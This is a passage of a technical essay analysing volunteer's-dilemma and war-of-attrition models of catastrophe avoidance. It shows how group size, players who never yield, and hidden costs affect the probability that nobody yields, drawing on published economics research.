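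*Group efforts when performance is determined by the "best shot"* (Barbieri and Malueg, 2014) found a similar pattern in a game where players choose how much effort to make and only the greatest effort counts. With private costs, adding players reduces the effort each type makes but raises the players' payoffs. With public costs, adding players reduces individual efforts and the level of the shared good.

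The contrast between welfare and safety is sharpest in very large groups, whose members do about as well as a lone player with the lowest possible cost. If that cost is 0.4, the lone player prevents the catastrophe by yielding and loses 0.4. Members of a very large group also lose 0.4 on average, but almost all of that loss comes from the catastrophe, which happens two times in five.

That measure is less reassuring when the catastrophe harms people who are not playing. Outsiders never have to yield, so they do not share the players' gain from yielding less. In the example with ratios from 0.4 to 0.6, replacing a pair with a group of ten raises the outsiders' risk by about half. Some outsiders, such as a firm's customers, may benefit when players press on, and those benefits would have to count too. But the theorem does not cover outsiders, and there is no reason to expect their gains and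 losses to balance as the players' do.

The welfare result still holds for irreversible losses if each player's L includes everything it would lose for ever, because its cost ratio is then correspondingly low. But L is the player's own valuation. A player who thinks only about the next few years, or ignores people not yet born, gives too little weight to a permanent loss and too much to the cost of yielding. If welfare is calculated from that player's preferences, accepting a greater risk of permanent disaster to avoid a recoverable setback is counted as a gain.

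Repeated exposure makes this exchange worse, because any savings from yielding less often are useful only to players who survive. If the same situation arose five times with the same odds, two players with P = 0.25 would have a 24% chance of avoiding catastrophe every time, while ten players with P = 0.38 would have a 9% chance.

### What the optimistic case depends on

The bottom row of the table depends on the assumptions that the players' ratios are independent, that some player may lose almost nothing by yielding, and that one player yielding is enough to prevent catastrophe.

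#### Independent ratios

An added player helps because they might have a low ratio when the others do not. This benefit disappears if all players share the same ratio because they face the same costs and read the same evidence. Suppose the common ratio is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1 and the players know its value. Averaging the complete-information formula over all possible ratios gives P = (n − 1)/(2n − 1), which rises from 0.33 for two players to 0.47 for ten, and towards 0.5 for very large groups. If each player's ratio is instead drawn independently from the same distribution, P falls from 0.25 for two players to 0.14 for ten, and towards zero for very large groups. An outsider who knew only the overall distribution of players' ratios across many separate games could not tell which case applied, and so could not tell whether adding players made catastrophe more or less likely.

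New players must also resemble the existing ones. If only those with high ratios choose to join, the group grows but gains few players who might yield.

#### Somebody for whom yielding is nearly free

P can approach zero only if the lowest possible ratio is zero or below. A player with a ratio below zero would rather yield than let another player do it. Bergstrom, Garratt and Leo (2017), in *Let Me, or Let George?*, looked for such people in an experiment. All but one member of each group received $10, and any of them could give up $1 or $4 to help the member who had received nothing. Only one donor was needed, and the first to volunteer paid, so people who wanted to be the donor had reason to volunteer as early as possible, while those who only wanted somebody to help had reason to wait.

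Bergstrom and colleagues estimated that between 15% and 36% of participants were "let-me-do-it" types. The share was highest when helping cost $1 and the donor received public recognition, and lowest when it cost $4 and was anonymous. Such people clearly exist when the sacrifice is small, but given the lower share at $4, there may be none when the sacrifice is larger.

Even when some players would always yield, they may do little for a small group. Suppose that 1% of players would always yield and the rest have a publicly known ratio of 0.5. The others then yield less often, by just enough to keep the chance that all of a player's rivals press on at 0.5. P is therefore the same as it would be without the 1%, and it keeps rising with group size until there are 69 players.

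From 70 players onwards, there are enough willing players that nobody else yields. Adding players can't make the others yield any less, so P is the chance that the group contains no willing player, 0.99^n. It falls to 0.37 with 100 players and 0.13 with 200. If the willing share is 15%, the lowest estimate in Bergstrom and colleagues' experiment, the others stop yielding at six players. P is still 0.42 with five players, the same as if nobody were willing, but it falls to 0.20 with ten, compared with 0.46 in the benchmark.

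These calculations assume that reluctant players respond fully to the size of the group. If they do not, adding players starts to make catastrophe less likely at a much smaller group size. In *Willingness to volunteer among remote workers is insensitive to the team size*, Hillenbrand, Werner and Winter (2025) found that 51% to 55% of online workers volunteered, whether their team had 3, 30 or 300 members.

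#### One yielder is enough

A large group with independent ratios probably includes at least one player who would lose little by yielding, but if many must yield, it may not include enough such players. Bergstrom and colleagues add this qualification to their optimistic conclusion. In *Organizing for Collective Action*, Battaglini and Palfrey calculate how fast the required number can grow with group size, n, when costs are independent and range down to zero. In very large groups, success becomes almost certain if the required number grows more slowly than n^(2/3), and impossible if it grows faster. The required number could therefore grow as the square root of n, but not as a fixed share of the group, such as one player in ten.

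## What do players who will never yield do to the odds?

A player who will never yield adds to the size of the group but not to the number of players who might yield. The added danger depends on the ordinary players, meaning those who would rather yield than suffer the catastrophe, because they may respond by yielding more often.

### How ordinary players can cancel out the stubborn ones

Suppose one yielder is enough to avert the catastrophe. Each player has an independent probability z of being a committed non-yielder. Everyone knows z, but not which players are committed. The ordinary players all have the same, publicly known cost ratio t.

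An ordinary player cares whether its rivals press on, but not why. As in the benchmark without committed players, it is indifferent when the chance that all n − 1 rivals press on equals t. A given player must therefore press on with probability q = t^(1/(n−1)), counting both the chance that it is committed and the chance that it is ordinary but presses on anyway. If s is the probability that an ordinary player presses on, then

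q = z + (1 − z) × s, so s = (q − z)/(1 − z).

A higher z lowers s but leaves q unchanged, because ordinary players yield more often, by just enough to offset the committed players. P therefore stays at t^(n/(n−1)). In the previous section, a few players who would always yield also had no effect on P, because the others offset them by yielding less often.

Ordinary players can offset a rise in z only until s reaches zero, which happens when z = t^(1/(n−1)). If z is any higher, every ordinary player yields for certain, so the catastrophe happens only if all n players are committed, and P = z^n.

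The table shows what happens when t is 0.1 and z is 0.3.

| Players (n) | Highest z that ordinary players can offset | Chance that an ordinary player yields, z = 0 | Chance that an ordinary player yields, z = 0.3 | P, z = 0 | P, z = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.10 | 0.90 | 1.00 | 0.01 | 0.09 |
| 3 | 0.32 | 0.68 | 0.98 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| 5 | 0.56 | 0.44 | 0.63 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| 10 | 0.77 | 0.23 | 0.32 | 0.08 | 0.08 |

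In a pair, ordinary players already yield 90% of the time, so they can't yield much more often, and P is nine times as high as it would be without committed players. In a group of ten, they yield less than a quarter of the time, so they can yield much more often. When z is 0.3, adding a third player to a pair makes the group much safer, even though it would make a group of only ordinary players more dangerous.

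The offset costs ordinary players nothing on average. As in the benchmark, their expected loss is t, whatever z is.

#### The offset works only on average

Ordinary players respond to the probability z because they cannot see how many committed players their group contains. In the group of five, each ordinary player presses on with probability 0.37. P is 0.007 if the group contains no committed players, 0.14 if it contains three, and 1 if all five are committed. Across all possible numbers of committed players, P averages 0.06, as shown in the table, but most of the danger is now in groups with several committed members.

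The players must also be right about z. If 30% of players are committed but ordinary players believe that none are, ordinary players yield only 44% of the time. P in the group of five is then 0.16, nearly three times as high as in equilibrium. If they believe that z is 0.3 when nobody is committed, P is 0.007. Overestimating z therefore makes this group safer, but it also rewards players for pretending to be committed.

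For an ordinary player, a committed rival is equivalent to an absent one. The game is therefore closely related to the one Hillenbrand and Winter (2017) analyse in *Volunteering under Population Uncertainty*, where players do not know how many others could volunteer. Not knowing this number encourages players to volunteer, as in the games of uncertain size in the previous section, and it did so in their experiment. A higher z also reduces the average number of rivals who might yield, which gives players a further reason to volunteer.

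#### Designated yielders need a backup

Groups whose members can tell one another apart might agree on who should yield. Hillenbrand and Winter rule out such equilibria in their game because the designated volunteer may be absent. Their conclusion does not apply to a fixed group with a small z. If t is 0.1 and z is 0.05, the other players would rather accept a 5% chance that the designated player is committed than yield themselves.

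If z is 0.3, a single designated yielder is too unreliable, but two are enough. Each of the two yields if it is ordinary, because there is a 0.3 chance that the other is committed. The remaining players press on, because the chance that both are committed is only 0.09, below t. P is then 0.09 for a group of any size.

In a group of five, this agreement is more dangerous than no agreement, which gives a P of 0.06 in the symmetric equilibrium. The agreement frees three players from yielding, so they no longer serve as backups. If no players were committed to never yielding, designating one player to yield would remove the danger entirely. When z is 0.3, the agreement is safer only in groups of 23 or more.

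### Hidden costs make the offset partial

Now suppose that ordinary players' cost ratios are private and spread evenly from 0 to 1. A given player yields if it is ordinary and its ratio is below the cutoff, which happens with probability (1 − z)t\*. The cutoff equation becomes

t\* = (1 − (1 − z)t\*)^(n−1).

With two players and z = 0.3, this gives t\* = 1/1.7, or about 0.59, compared with 0.5 when nobody is committed. More types of ordinary player yield, but not enough to keep P at 0.25. The table separates the direct effect of the committed players from the others' response.

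| Players (n) | P, z = 0 | P, z = 0.3, if the cutoff did not change | P, z = 0.3, in equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.42 | 0.35 |
| 5 | 0.20 | 0.34 | 0.26 |
| 10 | 0.14 | 0.27 | 0.19 |

The response removes a little under half of the added danger in a pair and about two-thirds of it in a group of ten.

When costs are private, extra yielding by ordinary players cannot remove all of the danger added by players who never yield. If P stayed the same, so would the chance that all of a player's rivals press on, and so would the cutoff. But with the same cutoff and fewer ordinary players, fewer players would yield, so P would have to rise. To replace the missing yielders, players with higher cost ratios must yield, and they will do so only if the danger is greater. When costs are public and equal, every ordinary player is already indifferent and needs no extra danger to yield more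 often.

The offset is therefore more complete when ordinary players are similar. If their ratios range only from 0.4 to 0.6, a z of 0.3 raises P for a pair from 0.25 to 0.28, rather than to 0.35.

P still falls as players are added, even when z is 0.3. In very large groups it approaches the lowest possible cost ratio, as it would if nobody were committed, because such groups include enough ordinary players with very low costs. A higher z only means that a group must be larger to be equally safe. If ratios are spread evenly from 0 to 1, P is 0.17 for a hundred players when nine in ten are committed on average, and 0.14 for ten players when none are.

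### Known and suspected non-yielders

So far, players have only suspected that some rivals are committed. If they know exactly which rivals are, the result can be quite different.

Consider a game with three players, where t is 0.1 for the ordinary ones. If all three are ordinary, each yields with probability 0.68 and P is 0.03. If everyone knows that one player will never yield, the other two play an ordinary two-player game. Each then yields with probability 0.90, and P falls to 0.01. If everyone knows that two players will never yield, the third yields because catastrophe is otherwise certain, and P is 0.

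Known non-yielders make this group safer because nobody can rely on them to yield. An ordinary player presses on hoping that somebody else will yield, and each known non-yielder leaves one fewer player who might. If m ordinary players remain and m is at least 2, P is t^(m/(m−1)), which falls as m falls. If one remains, P is 0, but if none remain, P is 1.

But identifying the committed players does not always make a group safer. If each player is again committed with probability 0.3, we can compare groups where nobody knows who is committed with groups where everyone finds out before choosing.

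| Players (n) | P if players only suspect | P if everyone knows who is committed |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.090 | 0.095 |
| 3 | 0.032 | 0.042 |
| 5 | 0.056 | 0.040 |
| 10 | 0.077 | 0.067 |

Knowing who is committed raises P in groups of two or three and lowers it in groups of five or ten. In the small groups, ordinary players who only suspect that others are committed yield nearly every time. If they learn that nobody in their group is committed, they yield less often, and P in a group of three rises from almost zero back to 0.03. If they learn that everyone else is committed, they are certain to yield, but they were already very likely to. In larger groups, ordinary players who only suspect commitment yield much less often. Groups with few ordinary members are then in serious danger because those members don't realise how few they are.

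### When several players must yield

Committed non-yielders matter more if one yielder is not enough. If k players must yield, a player's choice matters only when exactly k − 1 of the others yield, so with independent private ratios the symmetric cutoff must satisfy

t\* = C(n−1, k−1) × F(t\*)^(k−1) × (1 − F(t\*))^(n−k),

where C(n−1, k−1) is the number of ways to choose k − 1 players from the other n − 1. Battaglini and Palfrey use the same condition for a group that gains a benefit if it succeeds, rather than suffering a loss if it fails. When k is 1, the equation reduces to the earlier one. Committed players count as types with ratios of 1 or more, so F(t\*), the chance that a given player yields, can never exceed 1 − z.

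When k is above 1 and every player's cost ratio is positive, there is always an equilibrium in which nobody yields, because a player who yields alone achieves nothing.

Whether there are other equilibria depends on how the right-hand side, the chance that exactly k − 1 others yield, changes as yielding becomes more common. This chance is zero if nobody ever yields, rises to a peak, and then falls. *Group size and collective action in a binary contribution game* (Nöldeke and Peña, 2020) shows that if all players have the same publicly known cost ratio, and it is below that peak, the ratio equals this chance at two rates of yielding. There are then three symmetric equilibria, including the one in which nobody yields. If the ratio is above the peak, the only symmetric equilibrium is the one in which nobody yields.

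One of their examples has four players, two of whom must yield, and a cost ratio of 0.2. The peak is 0.44, which is above the cost ratio, so there are three equilibria, in which each player yields with probability 0, 0.08 or 0.69. The middle one is unstable. If players expect one another to yield less than 8% of the time, they stop yielding. If they expect more than that, yielding becomes worthwhile and its rate rises to 69%, where P is about 0.09.

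While the share of committed players, z, is below 0.31, ordinary players can still bring the overall rate of yielding up to 69%. This fully offsets the committed players, so the probability of catastrophe, P, stays at 0.09. When z is above 0.31, every ordinary player yields and P rises with z, reaching 0.31 when half of all players are committed. When z is above 0.92, the overall rate would be below 8% even if every ordinary player yielded, so the few ordinary players left stop yielding and catastrophe is certain.

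Known non-yielders can still reduce the risk, up to a point. Suppose that four of five players must yield and ordinary players have a ratio of 0.1. If nobody is committed, P is 0.007 in the best symmetric equilibrium. If everyone knows that exactly one player is committed, the other four must all yield to avoid the catastrophe. Each is willing to yield if it expects the others to, and P then falls to 0. If two players are committed, the catastrophe is certain. In the earlier case, where one yielder was enough, P reached 1 only when every player was committed.

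### The least possible danger

If at most n − k players can safely press on, the catastrophe happens whenever more than n − k are committed, whatever the ordinary players do. P is therefore at least the probability that more than n − k players are committed.

If every player must yield, one committed player is enough to cause the catastrophe, so its probability is at least 1 − (1 − z)^n. With z = 0.1, this minimum is 0.19 for two players. The table gives the minimum for larger groups.

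| Players who must yield | n = 5 | n = 10 | n = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Four in five | 0.08 | 0.07 | 0.04 |
| All but one | 0.08 | 0.26 | 0.61 |
| All | 0.41 | 0.65 | 0.88 |

Adding players reduces the danger from those who will never yield when one yielder is enough, because it becomes less likely that every player is of that type. It increases the danger when all or nearly all must yield, because each new player might be one who never will.

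The two middle rows match at five players, where four in five is the same as all but one. They diverge in larger groups because the number of players who can safely press on grows with the group in the four-in-five row but stays at one in the all-but-one row. When a fixed share of the group must yield, the floor approaches zero as the group grows if the share that can safely press on is larger than z, and approaches one if it is smaller. With z at 0.1 and a hundred players, the floor is below 0.001 if four in five must yield, since 20% can safely press on, but it is 0.94 if nineteen in twenty must yield, since only 5% can.

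These figures assume that players are committed independently. If a shared cause instead commits all of them with probability 0.1 and otherwise none, the floor is 0.1 for every group size and every k. This is much higher than under independence when one yielder is enough, and lower when everyone must yield.

### Why P can be far above the floor

P reaches the floor only if every ordinary player yields, which may not be an equilibrium. Suppose two players must both yield, z is 0.1, and ordinary players' ratios are private and spread evenly from 0 to 1. If all ordinary players yielded, each would expect its rival to yield with probability 0.9, so a player with a ratio above 0.9 would press on. That lowers the probability that a rival yields to 0.81, so players with ratios above 0.81 press on too. The cutoff shrinks by a tenth at each step and approaches zero, so in the only equilibrium nobody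 yields and P is 1, although the floor is 0.19.

Without committed players, everyone yielding would have been an equilibrium, and P could have been 0. That equilibrium disappears if players think there is a one-in-ten chance that an opponent is committed. With this spread of ratios, any smaller chance above zero also eliminates it.

With two players, this collapse depends on some ordinary players being almost unwilling to yield. If ratios go no higher than 0.5, a 90% chance that the rival will yield is enough for every ordinary player to yield, so P can stay at 0.19. But if ten players must all yield, the chance that the other nine are all ordinary is only 0.39. Players with ratios above 0.39 then refuse to yield, which makes the others less willing to yield until none do, and P is again 1.

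Even when every player has the same publicly known ratio of 0.1, nobody yields if the group is too large. With z at 0.1, P can stay at its floor in groups of up to 22 players if all must yield, or up to 35 if one player can safely press on.

A fixed limit on how many players can safely press on looks much less dangerous in models without committed players. *The shirker's dilemma and the prospect of cooperation in large groups* (Peña, Heifetz and Nöldeke, 2024) studies a game in which a group succeeds as long as the number of players who press on stays within such a limit. With a cost ratio of 0.1, very large groups succeed more than 99% of the time if the limit is one player, and about 94% of the time if it is four. Nearly everyone yields, because a player who presses on has a good chance of being the one who makes the group fail.

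But this good equilibrium is increasingly fragile. If enough players press on at the start, everyone gives up, and Peña and colleagues also prove that the share needed shrinks towards zero as the group grows. Any fixed proportion of committed players will therefore exceed it in a large enough group. The 99% success rate applies to groups that can count on having almost no such players.

### Is it better to need more yielders?

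When more players must yield to avert catastrophe, the requirement is harder to meet, but players also have less room to free-ride. *The Difficulty of Easy Projects* (Dziuda, Gitmez and Shadmehr, 2021) finds that the second effect is stronger when the stakes are high, for most standard cost distributions. A very valuable project is therefore more likely to succeed if it needs more contributors.

Suppose two players' private ratios are uniformly distributed between 0 and 0.2. If only one needs to yield, each hopes the other will. The cutoff is then 0.17, and P is 0.03. If both must yield, neither can free-ride, and in one equilibrium both always yield, so P is 0.

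Players who will never yield reverse this comparison. With z = 0.1, P is still about 0.03 if one yielder is enough, but at least 0.19 if both must yield.

The theorem and the example differ in how quickly the share of players unwilling to yield shrinks as the stakes rise. With ordinary cost distributions, a large enough loss from catastrophe makes almost everyone willing to yield. Dziuda and colleagues show in an appendix that their result reverses if very high costs are common enough. If the chance that a player's cost exceeds x falls in proportion to 1/x^α for large x, the reversal happens when α is below 1. Players that cannot yield, or do not believe in the danger at all, are a more extreme case, because no increase in the stakes would change their choice. If a fixed share of players are like this, P has a floor that remains even when the stakes are so high that every ordinary player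 yields, and the floor is higher when more players must yield.

Whether needing more yielders is safer therefore depends on why players refuse to yield. If they refuse because they would lose too much by yielding, the prospect of a worse catastrophe may persuade them. If they would refuse whatever the consequences, needing as few yielders as possible is better.

### What happens in large groups

Battaglini and Palfrey's model in *Organizing for Collective Action* includes players who will never yield because their costs exceed the benefit of success. Very large groups succeed if the required number of yielders grows more slowly than n^(2/3) and fail if it grows faster. In that case, beyond some finite group size, nobody yields in the only symmetric equilibrium, and P is exactly 1.

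In one of their examples, one player in five must yield, and costs are spread evenly from zero to 1.25 times the benefit, so a fifth of players are committed. Solving the cutoff condition for ten players, of whom two must yield, gives a P of about 0.32. With eighty players, of whom sixteen must yield, P is 1. The larger group has 64 ordinary members on average, so the floor is practically zero. It still fails because, at any cutoff those members might use, the chance that exactly fifteen others yield is too small to make yielding worthwhile for a player at that cutoff.

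The exponent 2/3 comes from a similar comparison. When k players must yield, the chance that exactly k − 1 others do so is at most about 0.4/√k, because the number of yielders varies too much for any one total to be likely. The cutoff cannot be higher than this. If f(0) is the density of players with ratios near zero, the share who yield is then at most about f(0) × 0.4/√k. For the group to have a reasonable chance of success, this must be at least k/n, which means that

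k^(3/2) ≤ 0.4 × f(0) × n.

The largest k that a group can manage is therefore proportional to n^(2/3). Committed players lower f(0), which reduces the constant but does not change the exponent. If ordinary players' ratios are spread evenly from 0 to 1, a thousand players can manage about 55 yielders when nobody is committed, 45 when z is 0.3, and 12 when z is 0.9. The sharp divide remains when players can act over several rounds. In *Dynamic Collective Action and the Power of Large Numbers*, Battaglini and Palfrey find that very large groups succeed either almost immediately or not at all.

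The result depends on some players having ratios close to zero and none having ratios below it. If some players would yield even when it made no difference, a large group would succeed whenever the required share shrinks towards zero, however slowly, because there would eventually be enough of these players to meet the requirement on their own.

#### Can an organiser help?

An organiser who cannot punish or pay anyone could ask who is willing to yield. If at least k players volunteer, the organiser picks k of them at random, and otherwise asks nobody to yield. A chosen player knows that exactly k − 1 others have been chosen, so it is willing to yield. Nobody yields in vain, and more players are willing to volunteer.

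An organiser makes a large difference in groups of realistic size. Battaglini and Palfrey give an example in which the required number grows as n^0.85 and a fifth of players are committed. Without an organiser, P is 1 for every group of 200 or more, but with one, a group of over 10,000 succeeds more than 20% of the time. If the required number grows faster than n^(2/3), the chance of success eventually falls to zero even with an organiser, and they prove that no other voluntary scheme avoids this.

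If no player were committed, the organiser could avoid the problem by drawing k names without asking who was willing. Everyone drawn would know the group needed them and would rather yield than let it fail, so a group of any size would be certain to succeed. Committed players would refuse if drawn, which makes the lottery unreliable. The organiser must therefore ask for volunteers, which lets ordinary players avoid being chosen by claiming that they would never yield.

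## What happens when players can wait and watch one another?

In a war of attrition, a player can hold out, see whether anyone else yields, and then decide again whether to continue. But the catastrophe may happen before anyone yields.

The biologist Maynard Smith first studied this model in 1974. *Dragon-slaying and ballroom dancing* (Bliss and Nalebuff, 1984) applied it to a group that needs one volunteer, where each member's cost is private. The player with the lowest cost yields first, so the longer nobody yields, the higher everyone's costs must be.

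### The price of waiting a little longer

Suppose that the danger ends as soon as one player yields, and that until then the catastrophe strikes at a constant rate r. If r is 0.1 per year, the chance of catastrophe in a year of deadlock is about 10%.

Consider a player with cost ratio t who could yield now or a moment later. If another player yields in that moment, the wait saves t. If the catastrophe strikes instead, the player loses 1 rather than t, so the wait costs it an extra 1 − t. The two sides balance when the other players yield at a combined rate of

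b = r(1 − t)/t.

A player prefers to wait if the others yield faster than a threshold rate, and to yield at once if the others are slower and will remain so. The threshold is 9r for a player with a ratio of 0.1 and 1.5r for one with a ratio of 0.4.

This condition comes from Kambe (2019), *An N-person war of attrition with the possibility of a noncompromising type*, which studies a group choosing a volunteer for a project. Kambe writes it as b = r(V − c)/c, where V is the project's value to a player, c is the cost of volunteering, and r is the rate at which players discount delayed benefits. A constant risk of losing the whole benefit reduces its expected value in the same way as discounting, so the same equations apply here with t = c/V. The probabilities of catastrophe given here are derived from those equations, since Kambe's paper does not include catastrophes. *Informational Effects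 in Conflict Escalation* (2026) similarly measures how long each side holds out by the accumulated hazard of disaster it will accept.

### Identical players

Suppose that n players have the same ratio and all know it. In the symmetric equilibrium, each one is indifferent about when to yield, so its n − 1 rivals must yield at a combined rate of b. Each player therefore yields at rate b/(n − 1), and the whole group at rate nb/(n − 1). The catastrophe happens if it comes before the first yielder, which has probability

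P₀ = r/(r + nb/(n − 1)) = t(n − 1)/(n − t).

With t = 0.1, this is 0.05 for two players, 0.07 for three, 0.08 for five and 0.09 for ten. It approaches t in very large groups, as it did when players had only one chance to yield.

P₀ does not depend on the hazard rate r, because halving the danger per year makes players wait twice as long on average. Other costs of delay make the group safer, because they give players a reason to yield sooner without adding to the danger. If players also discount the future at a rate equal to r, P₀ for a pair falls from 0.053 to 0.027.

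When two players with a ratio of 0.1 choose once, P is 0.01, so the chance to wait makes this pair five times as likely to suffer the catastrophe. Each player expects to lose t in both versions, since yielding immediately is always among its best options. When players choose once, part of that loss comes from both yielding when one would have been enough. Players who can watch each other never both yield, so their risk of catastrophe must be higher for the expected loss to be the same.

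### When some players may be unable to yield

In Kambe's model, each player is unable to volunteer with probability z, perhaps because a close relative is ill. Such a player cannot prove it, so the others must guess whether a silent player is unable to volunteer or is holding out, hoping somebody else will.

To keep one another indifferent, players must still yield at rate b/(n − 1) on average. But a player who has held out for a long time is more likely to be a committed non-yielder, so the ordinary ones must yield faster and faster to keep up the average. They cannot do this for ever. By some time T, every ordinary player would have yielded, and the probability that a given player has not done so has fallen from 1 to z:

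T = (n − 1) × ln(1/z)/b.

If nobody has yielded by then, all the players must be committed, and the catastrophe is certain. Adding this possibility to the earlier formula gives

P = P₀ + (1 − P₀) × z^(n + (n−1)t/(1−t)),

where the power of z is the chance that the group reaches T with no yielder and no catastrophe. The table uses t = 0.1.

| Players (n) | P, z = 0 | P, z = 0.3 | T in years, if z = 0.3 and r = 0.1 per year |
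|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.05 | 0.13 | 1.3 |
| 3 | 0.07 | 0.09 | 2.7 |
| 5 | 0.08 | 0.08 | 5.4 |
| 10 | 0.09 | 0.09 | 12.0 |

With two players, 0.09 of the 0.13 comes from the chance that both are committed. That chance falls quickly as the group grows, while the danger from ordinary players waiting for one another rises slowly. With z = 0.3, P is lowest with four players. In groups of five or more, committed players hardly change the odds, much as in the one-shot game.

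### Why a small doubt settles who yields

If every player is certain to be able to yield (z = 0), the waiting game has many equilibria. Any one player can yield immediately with certainty while the others hold out, which removes the danger. Any two or more players from a group of similar players can also wait one another out while the rest never yield.

Kambe proves that only one equilibrium remains for any positive z. Suppose everyone expects a particular player to yield at once unless it is committed. If it holds out, the others will conclude that it is committed, and one of them will have to yield instead. An uncommitted player would therefore gain by holding out, so the expectation cannot hold in equilibrium unless the others would respond too slowly for holding out to be worth the risk.

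The proof uses three conditions to determine the rates at which players yield, working backwards from the end of the contest to the start. No player can yield with positive probability at any single moment after the start, because the others would wait for that moment. At least two players must be yielding at any time during the contest, since nobody would risk waiting if no rival might yield. All ordinary players must have yielded by some finite time.

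Even a small doubt about whether players are able to yield can have a severe effect. Two identical players with a ratio of 0.1 could always avoid the catastrophe if both were certainly able to yield and they agreed on which one would. If each has even a tiny chance of being committed, the probability that either yields at the outset is zero, and P is at least 0.05.

### Players who visibly differ

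Suppose everyone knows that player 1 has a ratio of 0.1 and player 2 a ratio of 0.2, and that each has a 0.05 chance of being committed. Player 1 will wait only if player 2 yields at rate 9r, and player 2 will wait only if player 1 yields at rate 4r. Player 2, the more reluctant player, therefore yields faster during the contest, the same perverse pattern that Diekmann found in the one-shot game. Levin (2004), in *Wars of Attrition*, calls this outcome strange and shows that a small chance of never yielding pushes the model towards a more sensible outcome.

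The correction comes at the start. Both players must run out of ordinary types at the same moment, because neither would keep waiting for a rival known to be committed. At rate 9r, the chance that player 2 is still holding out falls from 1 to 0.05 in a time of 0.33/r. Player 1 yields at only 4r, so over the same period its own chance would fall from 1 to just 0.26. To reach 0.05, it must start at 0.19, which means that it yields immediately with probability 0.81. In general, this probability is

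1 − z₁ × z₂^(−b₂/b₁).

P is 0.015 for this pair, compared with 0.054 if both players had a ratio of 0.1. Making one player more reluctant lowers the danger by making it clearer which of them should yield.

#### Sitting out

In larger groups, some players may not yield at first. Suppose player 3 joins with a ratio of 0.4 and the same z. While players 1 and 2 contest, they yield at a combined rate of 13r. Player 3 is willing to wait as long as the others yield at a combined rate of at least 1.5r, so it does not yield. Once all of player 1's ordinary types have yielded, player 3 starts to yield too, and the combined rate drops to 5.5r.

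Kambe proves that the combined rate never rises over time. The players least willing to wait need others to yield fastest, so they finish first, and those who remain will tolerate a slower pace. The combined rate depends only on which players are active, and with m active players it equals the sum of their values of b, divided by m − 1.

Player 3 sits out at first, but its presence raises the chance that player 1 yields immediately from 0.81 to 0.89 and lowers P from 0.015 to 0.009. Player 2 will face another contest after player 1 has finished, so some of player 2's ordinary types must remain at that point. The contest between players 1 and 2 must therefore be shorter, which requires player 1 to yield more often at the start.

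Adding another player can undo this. If player 4 is identical to player 3, those two fight the last contest against each other, so player 2 has only player 1 to contend with, as in the original pair. The chance that player 1 yields immediately drops back to 0.81, and P rises to 0.014. Kambe shows that an extra player with a lower b than everyone else never reduces the chance of immediate yielding if the players are similar enough to finish together. Otherwise it may, as it does here.

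A willing player is most certain to yield immediately when it faces several equally reluctant ones. If the ratios are 0.1, 0.2 and 0.2, the two reluctant players would yield at a combined rate of only 8r in a contest with each other. Player 1 would wait only if they yielded at a combined rate of at least 9r, so it yields at once if it can. P is then 0.006, compared with 0.07 for three identical players with ratios of 0.1.

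In these examples, the player with the lowest ratio yields at the outset, but beliefs about commitment also matter. In the original pair, if player 2's chance of being committed fell below about 0.001, player 2 would yield at the outset instead, despite having the higher cost.

#### Would taking turns be safer?

A group could instead ask each member in a fixed order whether they will yield, and stop after the last. If z is below t, everyone but the last player prefers to decline and leave the decision to that player, who yields unless committed. If the group completes the round before the catastrophe can strike, P equals z for a group of any size. With ten identical players, t = 0.1 and z = 0.05, taking turns reduces P from 0.09 to 0.05. But this works only if the last refusal is final. As Kambe points out, a refusal often restarts the search, which returns the group to a war of attrition.

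### When costs are hidden

When costs are private, as in Bliss and Nalebuff's model, the cutoff t\* rises over time, just fast enough to keep a player at the cutoff indifferent. If ratios are spread evenly from 0 to 1, the time it takes to reach t\* is given by

r × time = (n − 1) × (t\*/(1 − t\*) + ln(1 − t\*)).

When two players face a hazard of 0.1 per year, the cutoff reaches 0.5 after about three years. If neither player has yielded by then, each knows the other's ratio is above 0.5.

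Adding up the danger over the whole wait, with u standing for t\*/(1 − t\*), gives

P = (n − 1) × ∫ u e^(−(n−1)u)/(1 + u)² du,

where the integral runs from 0 to infinity. The table compares this with the one-shot game and with players who all have a publicly known ratio of 0.5.

| Cost ratios | Timing | 2 players | 3 players | 5 players | 10 players |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All publicly 0.5 | One choice | 0.25 | 0.35 | 0.42 | 0.46 |
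| All publicly 0.5 | Waiting | 0.33 | 0.40 | 0.44 | 0.47 |
| Private, even from 0 to 1 | One choice | 0.25 | 0.24 | 0.20 | 0.14 |
| Private, even from 0 to 1 | Waiting | 0.19 | 0.17 | 0.13 | 0.08 |

Being able to wait makes catastrophe more likely when costs are equal and public, but less likely when they are private and vary widely. In the one-shot game, two players with ratios of 0.6 and 0.7 both press on, and the catastrophe is certain. If they can wait, the player with 0.6 will eventually yield unless the catastrophe strikes first. The option to wait also encourages players with lower ratios to delay, but this adds less risk than the late yielding removes. In a two-player game, the option reduces each player's average loss from 0.375 to 0.30.

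How quickly players can respond also matters. Battaglini and Palfrey study a version with separate rounds. The one-shot game is the extreme case, where nothing of value survives the first round. Suppose each round in which nobody yields carries a 50% chance of catastrophe. For two players with ratios spread evenly from 0 to 1, their equation gives cutoffs of 0.41, 0.57 and 0.66 in the first three rounds. The first is below the one-shot cutoff of 0.5 because some players who would yield in the one-shot game now prefer to wait a round. P is 0.24, between its values for a single choice and for continuous waiting.

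#### Hidden stakes

Players may instead know one another's cost of yielding but not how much the others would lose in the catastrophe. Li (2026), in *Multiple-Player War of Attrition with Asymmetric Private Values*, analyses many players whose hidden losses come from different distributions. As in Kambe's model, at most one player yields at the start with positive probability, and others become active one after another. Players who would lose more in the catastrophe yield earlier.

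One of Li's results implies that the number of players sometimes makes no difference. Suppose that yielding costs every player 1, and that their losses from catastrophe are spread evenly from 0 to 10. If the only drawback of delay is the hazard, P is 0.1, the cost divided by the highest possible loss, however many players there are. The one-shot game gives the same answer. The number of players doesn't matter because, for this distribution, the cost ratio multiplied by the hazard rate of F is always 1, the boundary between safety in numbers and danger in numbers.

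If each player's possible losses are spread evenly from 0 to a maximum that differs between players, only the highest maximum affects P. For other distributions, this holds only in very large groups, where P again approaches the lowest possible cost ratio.

### How far can these predictions be trusted?

The figures for hidden costs assume that players who look alike use the same strategy, but other equilibria may exist. *Multiplicity of Equilibria in the War of Attrition with Two-Sided Asymmetric Information* (Castillo-Quintana and Miranda-Romero, 2026) shows that there is always a continuum of equilibria when two players fight over a prize and neither knows how much the other values it.

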